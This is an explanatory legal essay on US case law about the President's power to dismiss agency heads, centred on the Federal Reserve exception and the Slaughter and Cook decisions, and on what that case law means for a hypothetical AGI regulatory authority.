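# The Federal Reserve exception to presidential removal power, and whether an AGI authority could claim it

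## What is removal protection, and why does the Federal Reserve have it?

The Federal Reserve exception is a rule of United States constitutional law that lets the governors of the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, keep legal protection against dismissal by the President. The heads of agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer deception, may not have this protection. The Supreme Court established both parts of the rule on 29 June 2026, when it ended the protection of FTC commissioners in *Trump v. Slaughter* and upheld that of the Federal Reserve governors in *Trump v. Cook*.

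The exception is relevant to a possible AGI authority, a body that Congress would create to license, test or operate artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The authority's designers might fear that a President would press it to clear a dangerous system before an election, or to favour friendly companies over hostile ones. If the authority ran AGI itself, whoever could dismiss its heads could probably decide what the systems were used for. No such body appears to exist in US law as of December 2026, so its legal position has to be inferred from cases about postmasters, trade commissioners and bankers.

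### Why the power to dismiss is the power to direct

Article II of the Constitution gives the President "the executive Power", the power to carry out and enforce federal law. It also has the President nominate and the Senate confirm principal officers, the senior officials who answer only to the President. Inferior officers work under another official, and Congress may let a department head or a court appoint them. The only way to remove officials that Article II mentions is impeachment and conviction by Congress.

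Removal at will means the President can dismiss an official at any time, for any reason or none. For-cause protection is a statutory rule that requires a sufficient reason for dismissal, such as misconduct. The usual wording, which covered the FTC, is "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". An independent agency is a federal body whose leaders Congress has tried to shield with for-cause protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), dozens of these agencies are led by a board or commission.

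A President who cannot fire a commissioner can still call to argue or complain, but the commissioner can vote the other way. Without removal protection, the same call is effectively an order, because the commissioner knows that refusing may lead to removal. The threat can influence votes even if nobody is fired. Chief Justice Roberts made the point in *Cook* that if any misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, a governor would know it, and that knowledge would influence what the governor said and how the governor voted.

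In the First Congress of 1789, James Madison argued that the President must be able to remove officers so that a "chain of dependence" would run from the lowest official up to the President, and from the President to the public. People who want agencies to answer to voters and people who want them out of politics agree that the power to dismiss officials makes them depend on the President. They disagree about whether that dependence is good and whether the Constitution lets Congress limit the removal power.

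### The cases before 2025

*Myers v. United States* (1926) arose after President Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 statute required. Myers sued for back pay and lost. Chief Justice Taft held that the President, who must see that the laws are carried out, must be able to remove the people who carry them out. The statute did not limit the reasons for dismissal, however, and the Court did not rule on for-cause protection, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

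It did so nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Roosevelt had asked William Humphrey, a Hoover appointee, to resign from the FTC two years into a seven-year term. Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt fired him without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. A unanimous Court ruled for the estate. Justice Sutherland wrote that Congress could protect FTC commissioners because their duties were "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative": they assisted Congress with reports and the courts with remedies, and held no part of the executive power. That description fit poorly, because the commissioners also brought charges against companies. Independent agencies relied on the decision for ninety years, until the Court overruled it in *Slaughter*.

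*Wiener v. United States* (1958) extended removal protection slightly, to a commission whose statute had no removal clause. President Eisenhower had dismissed a member of the War Claims Commission, which ruled on compensation claims from people imprisoned or interned during the Second World War. The Court inferred the protection because the commission only judged claims.

*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) concerned an independent counsel, a prosecutor whom a court appointed to investigate senior officials and whom the Attorney General could dismiss only for good cause. Prosecution is clearly executive work, so Sutherland's "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" labels could not justify the protection. The Court instead considered whether the restriction impeded the President's ability to perform his constitutional duty, and upheld it under this new test. The counsel was an inferior officer with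 a narrow job, and later majorities read the decision as covering little more than such officers.

From 2010 the Court began to limit removal protection. *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) concerned a board that oversees company auditors. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission could remove the board's members, and only for good cause. The Court assumed that the President could remove the commissioners only for cause too, and held that the two layers of protection together were unconstitutional. *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) concerned an agency with one layer of protection and a single director, who had a five-year term and the same protection as an FTC commissioner. The Court struck the protection down because giving so much power to one protected person was almost without precedent. Roberts recognised only two exceptions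 to the President's power to remove officers at will, one for expert bodies with several members and no substantial executive power, and one for inferior officers with limited duties and no say over policy.

*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) applied *Seila Law* to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose single director oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The director could be removed only "for cause", a phrase that came without the FTC's list of failings. The majority accepted that this wording seemed to give a President more room to remove the director, but struck the clause down anyway. It also said that disobeying an order is generally a cause for removal, which matters for the Federal Reserve because its governors' protection uses the same two words.

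### How the Federal Reserve is built

The Federal Reserve is a collection of bodies headed by the Board of Governors, whose seven members are nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate. They serve staggered 14-year terms, one of which ends on 31 January of every even-numbered year, so a President fills two seats in four years if everyone serves a full term. The President also chooses one governor as Chair for four years, again with Senate consent. The statute protects the Chair's seat on the Board but doesn't separately protect the chairmanship, and the legal scholars Bamzai and Nielson (2024) think a President could probably take the chairmanship away for any reason.

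Twelve regional Reserve Banks sit below the Board of Governors. Commercial banks own the Reserve Banks' stock, but it carries few of a normal shareholder's rights, and if a Reserve Bank closed down, its surplus would go to the United States. Each Reserve Bank has nine directors. The member banks elect six, three to represent the banks and three to represent the public, and the Board appoints the other three. The directors choose the Bank's president for a five-year term, subject to the Board's approval. Since 2010, directors with ties to regulated firms have had no part in that choice.

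Both levels are represented on the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets monetary policy by influencing interest rates and the supply of money and credit to stabilize prices and employment. Its main tool is a target range for the rate at which banks lend to one another, which it enforces largely by buying and selling securities. The twelve voting members are the seven governors, the president of the New York Reserve Bank, and four other Bank presidents in rotation. Richardson and Wilcox (2024) explain in *Federal Reserve Independence and Congressional Intent* that this membership was designed so that no single President can appoint a majority, as long as governors serve out their terms.

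The President has no statutory power to fire the five Reserve Bank presidents on the FOMC, but the Board of Governors does. In 2019 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, concluded that the Board has full power to supervise and remove them. A President who could dismiss governors at will could therefore install a compliant Board, which could then remove the Bank presidents. Wilcox (2026), in *Do Federal Reserve Bank Presidents Have For Cause Protection*, warned that the foundations of Fed independence could be much weaker than people have assumed. The Board must tell a dismissed Bank president in writing "the cause of such removal", but it is unclear whether that phrase limits the permissible reasons or only requires a letter. Either way, much of the Fed's independence depends on the governors' own removal protection.

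The Federal Reserve also differs from most agencies in how it is funded. Most agencies depend on Congress for yearly appropriations, but the Fed sets its own budget and lives mainly on interest from the securities it holds, with some fees from banks for services such as clearing cheques. After covering its expenses and setting aside money in a surplus account, it sends the rest to the Treasury. Congress can still change the law, but it cannot cut off the Fed's money through the annual appropriations process.

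### The two words in section 242

Under 12 U.S.C. 242, each Federal Reserve governor holds office "for a term of fourteen years" unless "sooner removed for cause by the ...". The statute does not define "cause".

The phrase dates from the original Federal Reserve Act of 1913, where it covered only part of the Board. The Treasury Secretary chaired the Board, and the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank supervisor, also sat on it. The President could fire both at will, but the other five members had ten-year terms and for-cause protection. Carter Glass, who steered the bill through the House, praised the long terms in his opening speech but did not mention the clause. His opponents thought the President would run the Board anyway.

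In 1933 Congress passed an Act that lengthened the terms to twelve years and dropped "for cause". It is not clear why Congress dropped the words. Bamzai and Nielson suggest that the omission may have been deliberate, because *Myers* had cast doubt on such clauses and Congress seems to have left them out of other new commissions at about that time. The 1935 hearings point more towards an accident. When Winthrop Aldrich, the chairman of Chase National Bank, raised the matter, Glass, by then a senator, answered that he "must have been asleep" when the words were removed. Richardson and Wilcox found that he had told two earlier witnesses in the same hearings that the protection was still law. If the Fed's main sponsor in Congress did not know about the change, it is hard to believe that Congress as a whole made a considered decision. However, someone did draft the change, and Glass himself wondered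 aloud about "covert action".

Congress restored the Board's removal protection in 1935 after a dispute over presidential control. Marriner Eccles, who then led the Board, proposed that its members should serve at the President's pleasure. He argued that an administration answers to voters for the economy and cannot manage it separately from the money system. The House passed his plan with few changes. In the Senate, Glass's subcommittee heard 60 witnesses, and almost all of them opposed presidential control. Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau wanted governors to be removable only by impeachment, like Supreme Court justices. Aldrich proposed limiting removal to listed grounds, including incapacity, neglect of duty and felony. Senators were also waiting for the Supreme Court's decision in *Humphrey's Executor*, which came on 27 May, a week before the hearings ended. The final Act restored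 the 1913 removal wording, lengthened the terms to fourteen years and took the Treasury Secretary and the Comptroller off the Board. It also gave the FOMC its modern form.

Bamzai and Nielson read the word "cause" as a sign that Congress meant to give weak protection. Congress had used a stricter formula for other agencies since 1887 but did not use it here, so "cause" might include a refusal to follow the White House on interest rates. Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach had concluded the opposite in 1965. The events of 1935 support Katzenbach. Eccles had asked for a Board that the President could replace over policy, and Congress refused. If "cause" included policy disagreement, the Act would have given the President most of what Eccles had requested. By the time of *Cook*, even the Government conceded that the clause rules out removal for policy disagreement.

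The clause addressed a worry that elected politicians have reason to want cheap credit now and leave the inflation for someone else to deal with. But the clause alone did not make the Fed independent. During the Second World War, the Fed held down interest rates on government debt to reduce the cost of financing the war, and it regained control of rates only through a negotiated accord with the Treasury in 1951. Eccles had told the Senate that nobody fit for the job would stay once the President wanted someone else. He overstated the point, but the Fed's independence clearly depended on more than law.

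By 2024 the clause was becoming harder to reconcile with the case law. Governors are principal officers, so the exception for inferior officers did not cover them. The exception for expert boards was little more help, because the Fed also writes rules under more than thirty statutes and can impose fines, which looks much like executive power. Bamzai and Nielson concluded that under the recent cases even weak protection would appear to violate Article II if the Fed were no different from an ordinary executive agency. They looked to the national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 for a reason to treat the Fed's monetary work differently.

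## What did the Supreme Court say about the Federal Reserve in 2025?

Two footnotes from earlier cases prepared the way for the Supreme Court's 2025 statement about the Federal Reserve. Both cases concerned the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lending and other consumer finance.

The first is footnote 8 of *Seila Law*, the 2020 decision that ended the removal protection of the CFPB's director. Justice Elena Kagan had argued in dissent that Congress had long given financial regulators some independence from the President, citing the Second Bank and the Federal Reserve among her examples. Chief Justice Roberts replied that even if those two had "a special historical status", the CFPB was too different to share it. That let him leave open whether the Fed had such a status.

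In 2024, the Supreme Court upheld the CFPB's funding, which comes from the Fed's earnings instead of yearly appropriations. A group of lenders had argued that this broke the Constitution's rules on public spending. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, so he had to explain why the Fed could fund itself if the CFPB could not. In footnote 16, he called the Fed a "special arrangement sanctioned by history". Although that case was about funding, the Court later quoted the phrase in *Cook* to support the Fed governors' removal protection, over Alito's dissent.

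### The order in *Trump v. Wilcox*

Early in 2025 President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which runs union elections and rules on unfair labour practices. He also dismissed Cathy Harris from the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees. Both had for-cause protection, and Trump gave no cause that the statutes recognise. Two trial judges reinstated them in March. A panel of the appeals court then allowed the dismissals, and the full appeals court reversed the panel seven to four, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads* (2025).

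The Government asked the Supreme Court for a stay, an order that suspends a lower court's ruling while the case continues. The justices granted it by six votes to three on 22 May, in a two-page unsigned order, *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025). The majority thought the Government was likely to show that both boards exercise "considerable executive power". It also thought that keeping a dismissed officer in power would harm the Government more than exclusion from office would harm a wrongly dismissed officer. The majority left open whether either board fell within an exception to the President's removal power. Wilcox and Harris were therefore out of their jobs, but the Court had not ruled that their dismissals were lawful.

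Neither of them worked at the Federal Reserve, but they warned that if the President could fire them because they exercised executive power, the same argument would let him fire the Fed's governors, and perhaps the other members of its rate-setting committee. On 17 April, the day after the Government filed its last brief, Trump posted that the "termination" of the Fed's Chair, Jerome Powell, "cannot come fast enough!" Five days later he told reporters that he had "no intention of firing him", according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Shields Fed While Letting Trump Oust Officials* (2025).

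The majority disagreed and gave its reason in one sentence. It called the Fed a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" that continues a "distinct historical tradition" begun by the First and Second Banks of the United States, the national banks of 1791 and 1816. It cited only footnote 8 of *Seila Law*.

### The sentence, phrase by phrase

"Uniquely structured" presumably refers to the combination of a presidentially appointed board, regional banks owned by commercial banks, and a committee on which the board and the regional banks both have votes. The word "uniquely" keeps the exception narrow, because other existing agencies have no obvious way to claim it by analogy. But the Fed is also unusual in other ways, including its funding and its board members' 14-year terms, and the majority did not say which features count. The phrase therefore leaves unclear whether a body with half of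 the Fed's features would qualify.

"Quasi-private" is the least accurate part of the Court's description. The Reserve Banks are partly private, but the removal protection belongs mainly to the governors, whose offices are as public as an FTC commissioner's. The prefix was also an odd choice for this majority, because the conservative justices' main complaint about *Humphrey's Executor* was that labels such as "quasi-legislative" disguised executive power. At the argument in *Slaughter* seven months later, Justice Neil Gorsuch was still objecting to "quasi-this powers".

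"Distinct" is the most important word in the phrase about tradition because it gives the Fed its own legal basis, one that begins in 1791 and could survive even if the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The claim that the Fed "follows in" this tradition is much vaguer. It could mean that the Fed has the same powers as the early banks, that it has the same independence, or only that it came after them and does a similar job. The majority offered no history to show which it meant.

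The sentence does not mention monetary policy. Taken literally, the majority's reason depends on the Fed's structure and historical lineage, not its work. This matters to anyone who hopes to extend the exception to a new agency, because Congress can copy the Fed's structure, and perhaps find a function that needs similar protection, but it cannot give the agency a founding-era predecessor.

### Kagan's objection

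Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She wrote that the Fed's independence rests on the same "constitutional and analytic foundations" as that of the NLRB and the FTC, mainly *Humphrey's Executor*. She argued that footnote 8 gave the majority no support, because Roberts had made an assumption there only "to humor a dissent", which was Kagan's own. She accused the majority of creating "a bespoke Federal Reserve exception" through the emergency docket, the Court's track for urgent requests. She added that if the majority wanted to reassure the markets, it would have been simpler to follow *Humphrey's Executor* and refuse the stay.

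This seems right as a description of the law in May 2025, because the Court had never held that the Fed's protection had a legal basis separate from *Humphrey's Executor*.

Kagan's objection is weaker as an argument that the Fed's protection could have no separate legal basis. That protection dates from 1913, 22 years before *Humphrey's Executor*, so it did not originate with that case. Kagan did show that the majority asserted an exception without justifying it. The majority's general rule was that the President may remove officers who exercise executive power on his behalf, and the long history of central banks does not by itself explain why a Fed governor who fines a bank is not such an officer.

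### Why the remark bound almost nobody

American courts distinguish a holding, which is what a court must decide to resolve the case, from dictum, which is anything else it says. Only holdings bind later courts. The sentence about the Fed was dictum, since the majority could have granted the stay without describing the Fed.

The order was also provisional. The majority declined to settle the status of the two boards before it, so it can hardly have settled the status of the Fed, which was not a party. Its disagreement with Wilcox and Harris was also narrow. They had argued that their cases "necessarily" implicated the Fed's removal protection, and rejecting that claim means only that a ruling on the NLRB does not decide the Fed's case. The Court could still have struck down the Fed's protection in a later case.

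The justices had little material. The Supreme Court's docket shows that the Government applied on 9 April, Wilcox and Harris responded on 15 April, and the Government replied on 16 April. The Court heard no oral argument. On the Fed, the order cites eleven pages from the two officials' responses, in which they argued that the Court could not separate the Fed from the other agencies.

In December, Solicitor General D. John Sauer, representing the Government, relied on the passage in *Wilcox* about the balance of harms. He called it "very persuasive" but conceded that it was "not binding on this issue". The passage on the Fed was also persuasive but not binding. It was a strong but imperfect hint about how six justices were thinking. Only two of them, Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, later joined the majority in *Cook*, where the Court also had to decide questions about procedure and reinstatement.

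### From *Boyle* to the *Slaughter* stay

The Court's next order, *Trump v. Boyle* in July 2025, made *Wilcox* more important in practice. The Court let Trump dismiss members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The majority acknowledged that the Court's interim orders do not settle the law, but it told lower courts to follow them when deciding whether to grant temporary relief in similar cases. That instruction helped the Government in cases about ordinary commissions. The order did not mention the Fed or directly protect it, but a lower court could infer from *Wilcox* that a Fed governor's case was not similar.

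The Court acted in *Slaughter* two months later. In March Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the FTC (BBC, *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*, 2025). Bedoya later resigned, but Slaughter continued the lawsuit and won in the trial court in July. On 22 September the Supreme Court stayed that ruling and took the case without waiting for the appeals court. Kagan dissented again, writing that the majority had handed the agencies to the President "stay order by stay order".

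The justices set two questions for argument. One was whether the FTC's removal protection violates the separation of powers and, if so, whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. The other was whether a federal court may prevent a person's removal from public office at all.

The second question put the Fed at risk because, if courts could not keep an official in office, the Fed's governors could lose their seats despite having full constitutional protection. A governor whom the President fired over interest rates might win in court and collect the unpaid salary while a successor voted in their place. In August, Trump announced that he was firing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denied. In September, she was still in office only because a court had ordered it.

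### What the justices asked about the Fed

The Court heard *Slaughter* on 8 December 2025. Justice Clarence Thomas began by asking Sauer for one example of a permissible limit on the President's power to remove a principal officer. According to the transcript, Sauer could offer none for officers who exercise executive power, but he mentioned "separate issues" about "particular historical pedigrees", apparently to allow for a Fed exception.

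Slaughter's side had warned that the Government's position would undermine the Fed's independence. Kavanaugh said he shared that concern and asked Sauer how he would distinguish the Fed from the FTC. Sauer repeated the sentence from *Wilcox*, drew attention to the words "unique" and "distinct", and said that the Government had not challenged the Fed's protection "in this case or any other case". He did not explain why the protection was constitutional.

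Kagan thought this answer missed the problem. The Government's central claim was that the Constitution gives the President all of the executive power. If that is true, she said, it hardly helps to point out that one agency has a history and another has a tradition. Nor would a footnote reserving judgment on certain agencies help much if the opinion's logic clearly covered them. Sauer answered that the Court had already adopted that logic in earlier cases. This was a fair defence of his brief, but it did not identify any limit to the logic.

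Slaughter's lawyer, Amit Agarwal, agreed with Kagan that there was "absolutely no principled basis" for exempting the Fed. He had a tactical reason to say so, since overruling *Humphrey's Executor* looked riskier if the Fed might lose its protection too. Several justices had worried that Congress could put commissioners beyond a President's control by giving them very long terms. Agarwal also made the good point that Fed governors already have much longer terms than FTC commissioners, and that the Government did not seem to object.

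Kavanaugh did more than the Government to explain the exception. He described it as resting on "history and tradition and function", adding function, which *Wilcox* had not mentioned. He listed it beside a possible second exception for specialist courts such as the Tax Court, whose judges do not have life tenure. On reinstatement, he warned that letting the President remove protected officials as long as he kept paying their salaries would be "an end run" around both exceptions.

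### The Government's concession

When the justices heard Cook's case on 21 January 2026, Thomas asked on what basis the Court should conclude that the Fed is an executive agency at all. If it is not one, Article II may give the President no power over its governors, in which case the Fed would need no exception.

In his reply, according to the Supreme Court transcript, Sauer acknowledged that scholars disagree about whether the Fed's buying and selling of securities is executive power or "essentially private conduct". But he said Congress had "packed on" ordinary regulatory powers over the years, such as rules on bank reserves and credit card fees, and that these were "quintessential executive power". He then repeated that the Government was not challenging the removal protection. The dispute was about what counts as "cause" and who decides.

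Sauer's positions in the two cases are hard to reconcile. In December he argued that the President must be able to fire any principal officer who exercises executive power. In January he argued that the Fed's governors, who are principal officers, exercise it. Together these claims imply that the President can fire governors at will, and Sauer avoided that conclusion only by not asking the Court to reach it. He chose not to challenge the governors' protection from removal, but he never said it was valid, and a later administration could challenge it. Because neither side in *Cook* asked the Court to strike the protection down, the justices heard the case against a special rule for the Fed in these two arguments mostly from people who were defending the FTC.

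## What rule did Trump v. Slaughter lay down, and what did it leave open?

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Trump had lawfully dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, because Congress had no power to give FTC commissioners for-cause protection. Trump had not accused her of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, but had told her that her continued service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. *Humphrey's Executor* did not allow dismissal on that ground, and the Court overruled it. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion, which Justices Alito, Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Barrett joined in full and Justice Thomas joined except for one part. Since the dismissal was lawful, the majority did not need to decide whether courts can reinstate a wrongly dismissed officer.

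### The argument from the text

Roberts began with the clause that gives "the executive Power" to a single President. The Constitutional Convention of 1787 made that choice knowingly. Most state governors at the time could act only with a council's consent. Some delegates wanted a similar arrangement because they feared that a single executive would become "the foetus of monarchy", but they lost. One person cannot carry out every federal law, so the framers expected Congress to create departments and officers to help. Roberts concluded that these officers use the President's power and have none of their own. If they could use it against the President's wishes, the country would in effect have the divided executive that the Convention rejected.

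Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, answered that having a single President does not require giving him unlimited power to dismiss officials. The Constitution does not expressly give him that power, and it leaves the creation of offices to Congress. Parliament had often restricted the English king's power to remove even senior officers, so she argued that the majority was giving the President a power the king had lacked. Her strongest evidence came from Alexander Hamilton, who wanted a strong single executive yet wrote in *The Federalist* that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint". Roberts replied that "displace" may have meant "replace", and that by 1793 Hamilton was describing removal as part of the President's executive power.

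The text alone probably does not settle the matter. The majority therefore relied heavily on what the First Congress did.

### The Decision of 1789

In 1789 the House of Representatives debated who could remove the head of the new Department of Foreign Affairs. Some members thought the Senate had to agree to a removal, since it had agreed to the appointment. Others thought Congress could choose any arrangement it liked. James Madison and his allies thought the Constitution already gave the power to the President. The draft bill described the secretary as "removable by the President", but Madison's allies persuaded the House to delete those words because they suggested that Congress was granting the power. The House replaced them with a clause about who would keep the department's papers whenever the President removed the secretary. Congress did much the same for the War and Treasury departments,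 and the episode became known as the Decision of 1789.

Roberts took the Decision of 1789 to mean that removal is a constitutional power like the pardon or the veto, which Congress cannot limit. Sotomayor argued that the House had settled only whether the Senate had a say in removals. No version of the bill would have barred Congress from limiting the grounds for dismissal. She quoted the legal scholar Saikrishna Prakash, who broadly supports the majority's view of the presidency but concluded in 2006 that the Decision did not go that far. Roberts replied that the two questions are "one and the same".

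A member of Congress could believe that the President needs nobody's permission to dismiss an officer and also that a statute may require a good reason. But Madison said that the legislature had "no right to diminish or modify" the power, and Chief Justice Marshall later described it as fixed in the Constitution. The majority therefore has good evidence of what Madison, who led the winning side, thought, but weaker evidence of what Congress as a whole decided. This weakness is unlikely to help a future agency in court, because lower courts must follow the majority's reading.

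### The early commissions

Sotomayor also argued that the founding generation had itself put some bodies partly beyond the President's control. She gave three main examples besides the national banks:

- The Sinking Fund Commission of 1790 was responsible for stabilising the national debt. The President could fire three of its five members, who were Cabinet officers, but the other two were the Vice President and the Chief Justice.
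- The Mint Board of 1792, which checked the coinage, also included the Chief Justice.
- The Revolutionary War Debt Commission of 1790 settled accounts between the federal government and the states. It had three members, whose decisions were "final and conclusive". The statute kept them in office until July 1792 and did not mention removal.

On the debt commissioners, Sotomayor relied on recent scholarship by Jane Manners and Lev Menand, who argue that lawyers of the period understood a fixed term to prevent earlier dismissal. An Act of 1820 offers some support. It gave many officials four-year terms "but" made them removable at pleasure, which suggests that a fixed term would otherwise have protected them.

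Roberts answered that the President could remove the members of all three bodies. The debt commissioners were presidential appointees, and no statute limited their removal. Hamilton had called them "distinct and Independant Officers", but he meant that they were independent of the Treasury. The President could not remove the Chief Justice or the Vice President from office, but Roberts thought he could have removed either of them from a commission. Sotomayor objected that there is no evidence of this ever happening, and that the President could not have named a replacement. Roberts did not think the inability to name a replacement was a problem, because the President would still be responsible for whoever remained.

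The early commissions that Sotomayor listed don't clearly support either side. None had a removal clause like the FTC's, and the President could always dismiss a majority of the Sinking Fund Commission. But Roberts's claim that George Washington could have expelled the Chief Justice from a body on which Congress had placed him is largely conjecture. After *Slaughter*, a new agency can no longer cite these commissions as founding-era models of an independent board. Of the early bodies on Sotomayor's list, the Court's majority treated only the two national banks as a possible basis for an exception.

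### Why the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*

Roberts called *Humphrey's Executor* a "dried husk" at oral argument in December, the ABA Journal reported. In his opinion, he accepted the case's 1935 test, which protects only officers with "no part of the executive power", and showed that the FTC fails it under later cases. The Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that suing to enforce a federal law is the President's responsibility. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), it treated agency rulemaking as executive even when the rulemaking resembles legislation. It conceded in *Morrison v. Olson* that even the FTC's 1935 powers would now count as executive "at least to some degree".

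According to Roberts, *Humphrey's Executor* survives only in its observation that an agency with no executive power may fall outside the rule of removal at will. He then overruled "anything more" that might be left of the decision.

The Court does not usually overrule a decision only because it was wrong. It also considers how well the decision fits later cases, whether judges can apply it and how far people have relied on it. Roberts thought every factor counted against *Humphrey's Executor*. He said nobody knew how to apply it, since lower-court judges disagreed about whether it covered all multimember agencies, only those balanced between the parties, or only those with a little executive power. Sotomayor answered that the Court had needed only one other case about a multimember commission in ninety years, and that its own emergency orders had caused the recent confusion. The opinions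 Roberts cited for these rival readings all date from 2024 or 2025, which gives her some support.

Her strongest argument was that Congress had relied on for-cause protection being valid when it built dozens of agencies. Within weeks of the 1935 decision, the House had amended the bill creating the NLRB expressly to take advantage of it. Roberts replied that Congress cannot legitimately rely on a decision that let it take power from the President. Long practice did not help her argument either. Over fifty years Congress had written nearly 300 "legislative vetoes" into statutes, which let it cancel executive decisions without passing a new law, and the Court still struck them down in *Chadha*.

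Slaughter also proposed a more modest rule, under which courts would uphold a limit on removal if Congress had acted reasonably in adopting it. Roberts called this "neither limiting nor much of a principle", because it might let Congress shield the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department. This may be the most damaging part of the opinion for an AGI authority. The authority's supporters would argue that Congress had an unusually good reason to keep AGI out of a President's hands, but the majority held that a good reason does not make removal protection constitutional.

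### The three powers and the test

The FTC enforces about 80 statutes. The Supreme Court identified three powers the FTC uses to enforce them and described each as executive.

The FTC makes binding rules. Congress banned "unfair or deceptive" business practices and left the commission to work out much of what that means. The commission also decides which documents a company must submit before it buys another, and when a website must get a parent's consent to collect a child's data. Roberts thought filling in a statute this way is executive work, even though the result looks like legislation.

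The FTC also investigates businesses and judges many of the resulting cases itself. It can order a company to change its conduct, and the company may face penalties for disobeying before any court has heard the case.

Finally, the FTC sues in federal court on behalf of the United States. In 2025 it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon. The agency chooses whom to sue and what to ask for, including refunds and civil penalties. The majority placed this discretion at "the very core of executive authority".

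Under the Court's test, an agency that carries out a statute against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it", and the President must be able to remove its leaders at will. The opinion sets no minimum for how much executive power the agency must have. *Seila Law* had recognised an exception for expert boards without "substantial" executive power, but Roberts wrote that the Court had long ago abandoned the idea of powers that are only partly executive. The majority did not say whether any one of the FTC's powers would have been enough on its own, but it probably would have been, since Roberts described each as executive without relying on the others. An AGI authority that wrote binding safety rules or fined developers would therefore fall under the test.

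But an agency may exercise executive power without acting against anyone. Frank Myers was a postmaster, and both Slaughter and the majority agreed that a President may fire postmasters at will. So a government body that ran AGI systems as a service could not escape the President's removal power merely because it regulated nobody. Reason's *Does the President's Removal Power Extend to the Voice of America?* (2026) raises a similar question about the government's international broadcaster, which produces news and regulates no one.

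### Which agencies lose their protection

The Court formally ruled only on the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service concluded that the President can now likely remove members of dozens of other commissions at will. Sotomayor named the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the Chemical Safety Board, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the MSPB. The NLRB has similar protection and faces similar problems. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) also discusses the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace discrimination.

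The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the most discouraging example for an AGI authority. It uses technical expertise to license a dangerous technology, which is close to what many people would want an AGI regulator to do. Under the majority's test, neither the danger nor the need for expertise is a reason to limit the president's removal power.

Courts are still hearing cases about some smaller bodies. In November 2026, a federal appeals panel considered the removal of members of two obscure government boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

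### What Part III-B left open

The majority found the FTC an easy case, so it said it had "no occasion today to define the bounds" of executive power. In Part III-B, which is little more than a page long, Roberts described several kinds of bodies whose status the decision does not settle. Thomas did not join this part, so it has five votes instead of six, and he wrote no opinion in *Slaughter* to explain why. He may doubt that any exception exists, or he may have thought the Court should not discuss bodies that were not before it.

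Roberts first recognised that some offices have no executive power, "or even sovereign power". He cited *Buckley*, which concerned the Federal Election Commission. Congressional leaders had chosen some of its members, and the Court held that a commission appointed that way could not sue to enforce the law. The commission could still gather and publish information, because Congress could have given that work to one of its own committees. *Buckley* was about who may appoint officials, and Roberts applied its distinction to who may dismiss them.

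This category has firmer support than the rest of Part III-B because Thomas did join an earlier part of the opinion, where Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". A body that studied AI systems and reported to Congress might qualify. But the FTC also investigates, and the majority treated that as executive work when the purpose was to enforce a statute. The distinction probably depends on whether the findings only inform Congress or also lead to legal consequences for the company under investigation. The Court has not said what happens when another agency must act on an adviser's findings.

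Roberts also mentioned private corporations that Congress has chartered, including the Boy Scouts of America, Georgetown University and a society of florists. Nobody thinks the President can dismiss Georgetown's leaders, so a federal charter does not by itself make an organisation part of the executive branch. These examples are little help in judging a chartered corporation that also has government powers, because none of the three regulates anybody.

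The majority placed the Federal Reserve in the next category, "functions traditionally handled outside the Executive Branch". It dropped the phrases "uniquely structured" and "quasi-private", which the Court had used in *Wilcox*. It now relied on the facts that the First and Second Banks both influenced monetary policy and that neither was under the President's full control. It was also more cautious, writing that the Fed "may" have a unique role "to the extent that" it follows in the Banks' tradition. The Court resolved that doubt the same day in *Cook*.

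The Fed is only "one example" of this category, so others are possible. But the new wording makes it harder for an agency to qualify by copying the Fed's design, because the category depends on a function's history. That history probably has to go back very far. Roberts noted that *Myers* had given "the greatest weight" to the practice of the early Congresses, and he did not accept more than a century of independent commissions as justification for the FTC's protection. Sotomayor asked why the exception should stop at monetary policy and how close a historical match must be, and the majority did not answer her.

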